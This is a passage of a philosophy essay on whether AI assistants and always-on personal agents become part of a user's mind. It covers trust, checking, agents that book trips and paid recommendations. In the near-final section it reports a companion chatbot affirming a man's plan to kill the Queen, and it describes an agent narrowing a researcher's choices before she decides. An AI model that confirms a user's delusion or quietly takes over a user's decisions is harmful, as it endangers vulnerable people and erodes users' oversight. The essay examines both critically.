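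The columns differ most clearly on the fourth condition. The man accepted the allergy note when he dictated it. He may never have accepted a note that he dislikes fish, if the software inferred it from his one complaint about a salmon recipe. He can't have accepted the menu earlier, because it didn't exist.

In *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026) expect AI tools to increasingly meet all four conditions. But they count information as endorsed if the user has approved of the AI's previous outputs, which is a much weaker requirement than the one Otto met, since he had accepted the particular fact. If approving of the source were enough, Rupert's objection about directory enquiries would apply to AI tools too.

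So we can make a good case that the dictated note is like an entry in Otto's notebook, but only a weak one for the menu. The blog post *Reclaim your extended mind* reaches a similar conclusion about its writer's AI agents. They were always there, easy to reach and trusted, but they didn't meet the condition of conscious endorsement because the writer didn't check everything they produced.

### The endorsement dilemma

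Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he believes what he reads in it without checking. A language model's wrong answers can look just like its right ones, so a sensible user often does check. But if the man checks every menu for sesame, he is treating the assistant like a cookery book, and it fails the condition of automatic trust. It would meet that condition if he never checked, but then a mistake in a menu may one day make his niece ill.

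Margondai and colleagues accept the first half of the dilemma and say that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Part of their case is that models' answers sound confident whether or not they are right, but the studies they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier. Better models need less checking, which makes the dilemma less serious for general questions, but they help less with notes about the user. If the niece has a new allergy and nobody has told the assistant, a better model will still lack that information.

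People with unreliable memories still have memories, so an assistant that someone trusts too much could still be part of their mind. The second half of the dilemma therefore isn't really an objection to extended cognition. The dilemma is a problem only for people who want an assistant to be both part of the mind and safe.

### Dropping the condition

One option is to stop requiring automatic trust. Margondai and colleagues recommend the idea of "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders*. A cognitive extender is a physical or virtual thing outside the person that is coupled with them to aid or improve their cognition, and whose benefit disappears completely when it is gone. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

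Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to explain coupling. Someone who has a program translate a novel has outsourced the work. If they then study the result and learn to translate better, they have internalised part of the work. The program is an extender when a person who knows both languages a little works with it regularly, giving it the easy passages, translating the hard ones themselves and correcting sentences that make no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the person and program together to translate much better than either could alone.

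The pair works so well partly because of checking, so the example supports dropping the requirement of automatic trust. Hernández-Orallo and Vold leave that requirement out of their definition but don't argue against it. When they summarise Clark and Chalmers, they list only that the resource must be constant, accessible and reliable.

The definition also has an odd consequence for the bookkeeper whose calculator broke. The calculator was an extender if the bookkeeper's unaided score is now no higher than it was before they started using it, because none of the benefit remains. If the score is higher, some of the benefit remains, so the calculator was not an extender. Yet the bookkeeper may have used it in exactly the same way in either case. Any lasting effect is worth measuring, but it seems a strange test of whether the calculator was part of the bookkeeper's thinking at the time.

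Without automatic trust, the distinction between parts of the mind and useful tools depends mostly on coupling, which Adams and Aizawa argued isn't enough.

### Trusting some answers and checking others

People don't trust their own memories completely either. Someone may walk to a friend's house from memory but look up their passport number before typing it into a form. Clark's later version of the condition requires only that the person not *usually* scrutinise the information, so a user who checks some answers and accepts the rest could still meet it.

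Selective checking can also save effort. Suppose 90 of a user's 100 questions are routine, with a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and the other 10 are difficult, with a 20% chance. The user can expect 0.9 errors from the routine questions and 2 from the difficult ones. Checking only the difficult answers would catch about 69% of the errors with a tenth of the work of checking everything, assuming each check finds any error in the answer.

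This works only if the user can tell which questions are difficult for the model. The reminder experiments showed that people sometimes misjudge even their own memories. An AI model may be harder to judge, because a question that is easy for a person can be hard for the model. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue that users should match their trust to how trustworthy a model is, but that this is difficult when they can't see what data it learned from or how it produces an answer.

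Selective trust is therefore a good answer to the claim that any checking rules out extended cognition, but a weaker answer to the worry about safety.

### Deciding what to let in

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see the threats and promise of AI. If he is right, people cannot avoid thinking with outside resources, so they have to decide which ones to use and on what terms.

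Otto can trust his notebook without checking it because he decided what to write in it, so he did most of the checking beforehand. The man with the allergic niece could do the same by reading each note before the assistant saves it and reviewing the list from time to time. This mostly solves the dilemma for stored notes. It also gives the fourth condition a practical use, because accepting a note earlier lets a person trust it safely later.

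The solution doesn't cover what the model writes. Even if every note is correct, the search can miss one, or the model can put tahini, which is made from sesame, in the salad dressing. An assistant that displayed the original note beside the menu would be closer to Otto's notebook, because the man would at least see the words he had accepted.

Another response is to rate how closely a person and a technology are integrated instead of answering yes or no. Wilson and colleagues describe a proposal by Heersmink and Sutton that does this using measures such as trust, ease of access, how long the relationship lasts and whether information flows both ways. Heersmink and Sutton rated Google search as more closely integrated with its users than Wikipedia on these measures. A user who checks every answer would score low on trust but could still score high on the rest. These ratings describe people's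 use of AI better than a yes or no does, but they don't settle the dispute with embedded cognition.

### A tool that talks back

Another objection is that people notice an assistant too much for it to be part of them. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, explains the idea behind this objection, which goes back to the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A skilled carpenter thinks about the work, not the hammer, unless the hammer breaks. A blind person who is used to a cane feels the pavement through it without attending to the cane. Wheeler calls this transparency. Some philosophers think a tool can be part of the mind only if it disappears from the user's awareness in this way, a view Wheeler explores but doesn't defend.

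Chatbots seem to fail this test because they reply, and a user who feels that they are talking to someone is unlikely to feel that they are just thinking. Heersmink and colleagues say that users can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something less than a person but more than an object. A chatbot uses the word "I", responds to follow-up questions, and often displays its replies word by word, as if someone were typing.

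However, the same paper supports the objection only in part, because it says that chatbots can also become transparent. A practised user may fall into a smooth rhythm of question and answer and think only about the subject. Heersmink and colleagues warn that both experiences can lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should.

A resource probably doesn't have to go unnoticed to count as part of the mind, either. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject that requirement in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, and deny that how something feels can settle whether it is part of the mind or only affects it. Otto's notebook would probably fail the requirement too, since he has to find the right page and read it. Even a person's own memory can be hard to ignore when they struggle to recall a name.

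Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, goes further and treats conversation as the way language models take part in human thinking. On this view, the fact that a model replies can't be a reason to exclude it from that thinking. But if conversation were enough to make something part of a person's mind, almost everyone they talk to would qualify, and few people would count even a helpful colleague as part of their mind.

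The man with the niece sees the assistant's reply, but he may not see which stored notes the software added to his request. These hidden notes are the part of the assistant most like his own memory, because they shape what happens next without his attending to them. They are also the part he most needs to see if one of them is wrong. Wheeler argues that designers of AI tools should reconsider the aim of making them disappear from the user's attention. If extended cognition requires this kind of transparency, making an assistant's notes easier to notice would also make them less likely to be part of the user's mind.

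### Whose understanding is it?

People who use an assistant may also mistake its understanding for their own. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* compares language models with calculators. Calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but the rules of arithmetic are precise and anyone can look them up. A language model's sources are harder to trace, and people use it for work that would otherwise exercise their judgement. A model asked twice about a difficult statistics puzzle might give two different explanations that both sound right to a non-expert. The article also argues that language models can't think, but the worry about users doesn't depend on this, because a person can just as easily mistake a good teacher's understanding for their own.

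A supporter of extended cognition might reply that there is no illusion, because if the assistant is part of the user, the user understands whatever they can explain with its help. For facts, this is at least consistent with what Clark and Chalmers say about Otto, who knows the address as long as he has his notebook.

But people also predict what they can do alone, and these predictions can be wrong whether or not the mind includes external aids. The people who had looked facts up online and the Turkish students with the guided tutor both overestimated how well they could do unaided, and believing in extended cognition wouldn't have made their estimates more accurate.

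Understanding also matters while the assistant is still available. To use an explanation well, a person has to notice when part of it doesn't follow or doesn't fit their situation. The beginner who accepts a Trio timer without knowing what `await` does can't do this, and may not know what to ask the assistant. In *What 'Extended Me' knows*, Clark finds a related tension when he asks how the view that knowledge comes from a person's own cognitive skill could apply to people whose abilities depend partly on tools.

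This makes selective trust harder than the earlier calculation suggests. A user needs some understanding of a subject to know which answers to check, and someone who overestimates their understanding will check too few. The man planning dinner, for example, may read the whole menu carefully and still serve tahini if he doesn't know that it contains sesame.

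## A personal agent that acts unprompted: tool or another thinker

A personal agent is an AI assistant with access to a person's accounts that can work on tasks for days or weeks and start some of them without a request. It might suggest a menu to the man planning dinner for his niece before he asks, whereas now he gets one only when he asks.

Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) says the agent makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person has mentioned only once. For example, it can suggest a dinner party menu that accounts for friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It also keeps working after the person closes the app.

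OpenAI launched its own agents, called dots, three weeks later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users tell a dot what they want to achieve, link it to the relevant apps and decide which steps it may take without asking. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The dot spots the new price, checks whether the shop will match it, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

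Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that when the user is busy with other things, the dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using tools that can't change anything. One early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

Both companies therefore let the software start a task but have it check with the user before sensitive steps such as buying something. These are the companies' own descriptions, which don't show how often the suggestions are good.

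### Who decides what when an agent books a trip

Suppose a researcher has told her agent to manage her work email. An invitation arrives to speak at a conference in Lisbon. The agent picks it out, checks her calendar, compares 60 flights, drafts an acceptance, and shows her the draft and three of the flights. The case is realistic, since CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the jobs OpenAI says dots can do.

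| Step | Who sets the goal | Who generates the options | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the invitation | The researcher, very broadly | The agent | The agent |
| Deciding whether to go | Nobody, explicitly | The agent, which offers only acceptance | The researcher, if she stops to think about it |
| Comparing flights | The agent, by assuming she will go | The agent | The agent picks three, and she picks one |
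| Drafting the reply | The agent | The agent | The researcher |
| Booking | The researcher, by choosing a flight | The agent | The researcher approves the payment |

If she had dealt with the email herself, she would probably have decided whether to go before looking at flights. Now the flights and the acceptance are ready before she has decided anything, and saying no means throwing away finished work. So the agent has taken over more than low-level operations, because she no longer clearly sets the goal.

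She gives her approval late in the process, and it covers little of the decision. According to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, a user paying through a dot reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This review should let her notice if the flight is to the wrong city. It won't show her that one of the 57 rejected flights left at a better time, or that she would rather spend those three days writing.

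The table would change if she told the agent to report invitations but leave the flights until she had decided to go. She would then set the goal for every later step, and the agent would still save her most of the work.

### Has she extended her mind or hired help?

The agent, not the researcher, weighed price against departure time. If a human secretary had done this, we would say that the researcher had delegated the task. If the researcher then believed that the conference ended on Friday because the secretary told her so, she would have accepted testimony, or someone else's word. The secretary's reasoning would not become the researcher's in either case. According to the objection from agency, the same is true when software does the work.

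Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, trace this kind of doubt to an intuition that people must keep some control or authorship over a process for it to count as their own thinking. Control can't be the whole answer, because people don't control much of what goes on in their own heads, such as which email catches their eye. If an unconscious process in the researcher's brain had picked out the invitation, we would call it part of her thinking. By the parity principle, the agent's search should therefore count too, but this argument has a problem, because it would also count the secretary's search.

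Some supporters of extended cognition accept that minds can extend into other people. Clark and Chalmers, for example, suggested that one partner in a couple might hold some of the other's beliefs. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) cites research on long-married couples who reconstruct a past event together. Each adds details and corrects the other, and the resulting memory doesn't belong to either of them alone.

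This reply is good for couples but weak for the flight comparison. Both partners were at the event, both contribute to the memory, and each can tell when the other is wrong. The researcher contributed nothing to the comparison and saw only its result. If that were enough to make the comparison part of the researcher's thinking, the thinking of a large company's head would include thousands of thoughts a day that employees have and the head never hears about.

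Calling the agent another thinker may also be wrong. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that AI systems have no purposes of their own, although human purposes shape what they produce. They compare these systems to one that learns from traffic data and then lays out a city's road signs. The signs would slow cars near schools, but neither the signs nor the system would want anything. On this view, the researcher has delegated work, but not to a colleague.

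Companies present these agents both as part of the user and as something separate. Reynar reports that OpenAI calls a dot "an extension of you", but *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse's users can give their agent a name and an avatar. A separate name and address make an agent feel more like a second party, but neither that feeling nor OpenAI's slogan settles whether the agent is a tool or another thinker.

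Forgetting that the agent gave her the Friday date doesn't make the agent part of the researcher's mind. The belief is hers, but people often forget who told them something, and that doesn't make the person who told them part of their mind. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should count as part of the self, but they also stress source monitoring, the ability to keep track of where information came from, because it lets people discount unreliable sources.

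I think the objection succeeds for the flights, where the agent did the whole comparison out of her sight. It is less convincing when a person and a system take turns working on the same task.

### A word that arrives mid-sentence

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo begin with a conversation at a conference. A speaker says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is "too…", and can't find the next word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The speaker already held the opinion, but the colleague supplied part of the wording.

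The term "midtended cognition" describes a process that falls between an intention that forms inside a person and a process that extends outside them. It involves a person, a system that generates material, and the thing they are making. Cognition is midtended when the system's contributions become part of how the person intentionally makes the thing, and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

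Two measures, depth and width, help show which cases qualify as midtended cognition. Depth is how finely the contributions of the person and the system interweave. At the shallow end, they exchange whole emails or paragraphs, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call conversation. Midtended cognition begins deeper, when the person and the system take turns adding single words or strokes of a drawing. Width is how much the system takes into account, which can range from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read.

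By these measures, the conference agent is wide but shallow. It draws on the researcher's email and calendar, but it gives her a finished letter and list of flights, so this isn't midtended cognition. It might be if she were typing the reply herself while the software kept suggesting the next few words.

In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its programming tool, that suggests the user's next message. The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion and can edit it before sending. This feature is hard to classify. It counts as conversation by the measure of depth, because each suggestion is a complete message. But users normally say what they want in these messages, so the software is contributing to the goal itself. Which part of the work a system contributes to may matter more for a person's intentions than the size of each contribution.

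Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo support their account with argument and imagined examples, not experiments. They argue that older theories of extended cognition assumed that the external part was passive. A potter's clay resists and bends, but it doesn't anticipate the next movement of the potter's hands and start shaping itself. Their theory describes this difference between AI and a notebook well.

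A definition that already counts the system as part of the person's thinking doesn't show that it is. If a colleague suggests the word "abstruse" to a speaker, Adams and Aizawa could say that the colleague caused the speaker to think of the word and the speaker did the rest. A sense of authorship is also weak evidence. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness, or because they fear their own version would be worse.

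### From predicting a person to being part of one

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, makes a bolder claim. An AI system that learns from someone for long enough can change from a model of that person's thinking into a component of it. Zhao sets three conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

- **Adaptation in both directions.** The system learns how this particular user decides things, and the user changes in ways that depend on this particular system, over at least six months.
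- **Functional equivalence.** The system's output passes for the user's own, including in new situations, and its internal structure matches the user's, for example in which options it treats as similar.
- **Causal coupling.** Changing the system changes what this user goes on to think or do, and affects them differently from other users.

Zhao gives an example of how to set the standard for the second condition. Suppose people can predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy, and this varies by about 8% from person to person. The system's accuracy may be lower by that proportion, so it must reach 0.92 × 75%, or 69%. An agent could therefore meet the standard while getting about three in ten decisions wrong.

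These conditions give a very different result from Clark and Chalmers's. Zhao classes a notebook, the standard example of an extended mind, as a mere tool because it only stores things. Ordinary autocomplete, the sort of word suggestion that Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo have in mind, ranks just above the notebook but is still a tool. Zhao's examples of the first real stage of integration include personal AI assistants, which mostly work at the conversational level that Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo set aside.

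The evidence that agents become part of a person is thin. Zhao points to products that already learn people's schedules or writing styles, and to a test in which written instructions from human experts raised the share of tasks AI agents completed by 16 to 23 percentage points. The test shows that expertise helps the agents, not that the agents become part of the experts. Zhao also says that workplace agents built from an employee's records meet all three conditions, but places current ones in the two lowest categories, which count as tools.

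Two earlier studies come closer. In one, programmers reorganised their work around an AI coding assistant. In the other, people who wrote with a language model shifted their stated opinions towards the model's, and the shift outlasted the session. Zhao accepts that these people may simply have been swayed or have lost some skill, and that neither study measured all three conditions.

Zhao proposes testing the person and the system together to tell integration from loss of skill. If the pair does at least as well as the person once did alone, the ability has moved into the system and hasn't been lost. By that test, the bookkeeper whose unaided score fell from 90 to 80 has lost nothing, because they still score 99 with the calculator. That seems wrong, because they can do less than before without the calculator, and an ability can both move into a tool and decline in the person.

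Zhao considers the strongest objection to be that an accurate model of a person needn't become part of the person, just as an accurate weather model doesn't become part of the atmosphere. Zhao replies that an agent that keeps influencing its user is inside the process it models, unlike a weather model. Anyone who still sees a difference between such an agent and a real part of the mind should name one that we can observe.

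A husband of thirty years also learns his wife's habits, predicts her choices and influences them, but most people would still say that they have two minds. A supporter of embedded cognition doesn't have to find an observable difference either. Rupert accepts the same facts about how people rely on their surroundings but disagrees about how to classify them. Most of the findings that Zhao says would refute the theory, such as predictions that stop improving for two years despite ten times more data, would only test how well AI can learn a person's behaviour. Even if every prediction came true, Rupert could still call the agent a very good tool.

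### What if a company can change it?

Companies sometimes alter or withdraw their agents. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and directs users to a newer one. Anyone who had organized their working day around the old agent would have had to set up a new routine.

Companies could also steer people through these agents. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner wearing AI glasses who hesitates over the wine list. A voice in the diner's ear recommends a white wine that suits the fish, the weather and the diner's tastes. Two other wines would have suited just as well, but this one's producer had paid for the recommendation. The diner orders it and feels the choice was entirely their own.

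Something could be part of a person's mind even if a company can change it at will. Surgeons and drugs can change a brain without making it any less a part of the person. If the maker of Clark and Chalmers's imaginary shape-rotating implant could switch it off remotely, few people would want one, but the rotations it performed could still be part of the user's thinking.

The notebook conditions give a better reason for doubt. Otto accepted each address before he wrote it down, but the researcher never accepted the order in which the agent lists flights. The list therefore fails the acceptance condition whether or not an airline pays to move its flights up. A payment would mainly be a reason for her to trust the agent less, though she may never find out that the order changed.

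Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, draws the opposite conclusion from company control. Stronge argues that if phones and similar devices are parts of people's minds, their owners are paying rent on part of their own mind and finding advertisements in it. Interfering with such technology is therefore a matter of bodily and mental autonomy as well as consumer protection. Stronge calls for public or cooperative ownership and for AI systems that people can run on their own devices.

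Under public ownership, somebody else would still control the system, and a person who doesn't want a company to steer their thinking may not want a government to do it either. Running the system locally deals with the problem more directly. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts a user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds, so even Meta can't read them. That would protect privacy but wouldn't by itself stop a company from changing the model or closing the service.

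Many of these protections make sense whether or not the agent is part of the mind. A law that forbids manufacturers from remotely disabling wheelchairs doesn't have to declare a wheelchair part of its user's body. Similarly, a law could require companies to disclose paid recommendations, or to give users notice and a copy of their stored notes before shutting down an agent. Extended cognition would strengthen the case for protection but also complicate it. If the agent is part of the user's mind, a company might need consent even to correct a mistake in it.

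### Believing something false together

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling a chatbot companion called Sarai about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin from the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films. The chatbot's replies affirmed this belief, called him "well trained" and assured him the plan could work. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

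Osler uses the case to argue that people and chatbots can build false beliefs together, and calls these beliefs distributed delusions. The AI may introduce an error into a process the person relies on, for example if the researcher's agent recorded a promise she had never made and she came to remember making it. Or the person may supply the false belief and the AI may confirm and add to it, as happened with Chail.

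Osler finds the second way more interesting because it depends on a chatbot being always available and holding personal details, like Otto's notebook, while also answering like a friend. When two people remember something together, each gives the other the sense that it really happened that way. A chatbot seems to do this too, which a notebook can't, but it may do so without a friend's knowledge of the world or willingness to object.

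If Osler is right, an extended mind can be worse than an unextended one. Clark and Chalmers's argument allows this. Otto's imaginary twin, whose notebook had the wrong address, had a false belief that was partly in the notebook, and ordinary memories can be false too. So an agent could be part of someone's mind without being good for them, and the harm a chatbot does is no evidence that it isn't part of the mind.

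A more cautious reading is that Chail's beliefs were entirely his own and the chatbot helped to cause or strengthen them. Osler contrasts distributed delusions with beliefs that simply pass from one party to the other, and Chail's beliefs didn't come ready-made from the chatbot. But two parties can influence each other without forming a shared mind. For example, two friends can talk each other into a bad investment, and each still has their own belief about it.

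I find the cautious, causal reading more convincing in this case. Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin before it agreed with him, and Osler notes that he had a clinical diagnosis of delusional thinking and hallucinations. Nobody can know from one case whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot's encouragement. On the causal reading, the replies could still have done serious harm, and the maker's role is easier to describe, as an outside influence on a vulnerable man.

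Either way, requiring the user's approval is a poor safeguard against this kind of error. An agent that asks before it sends an email or buys a ticket gives the user a chance to catch its mistakes, but a user who shares the mistake will approve the action.
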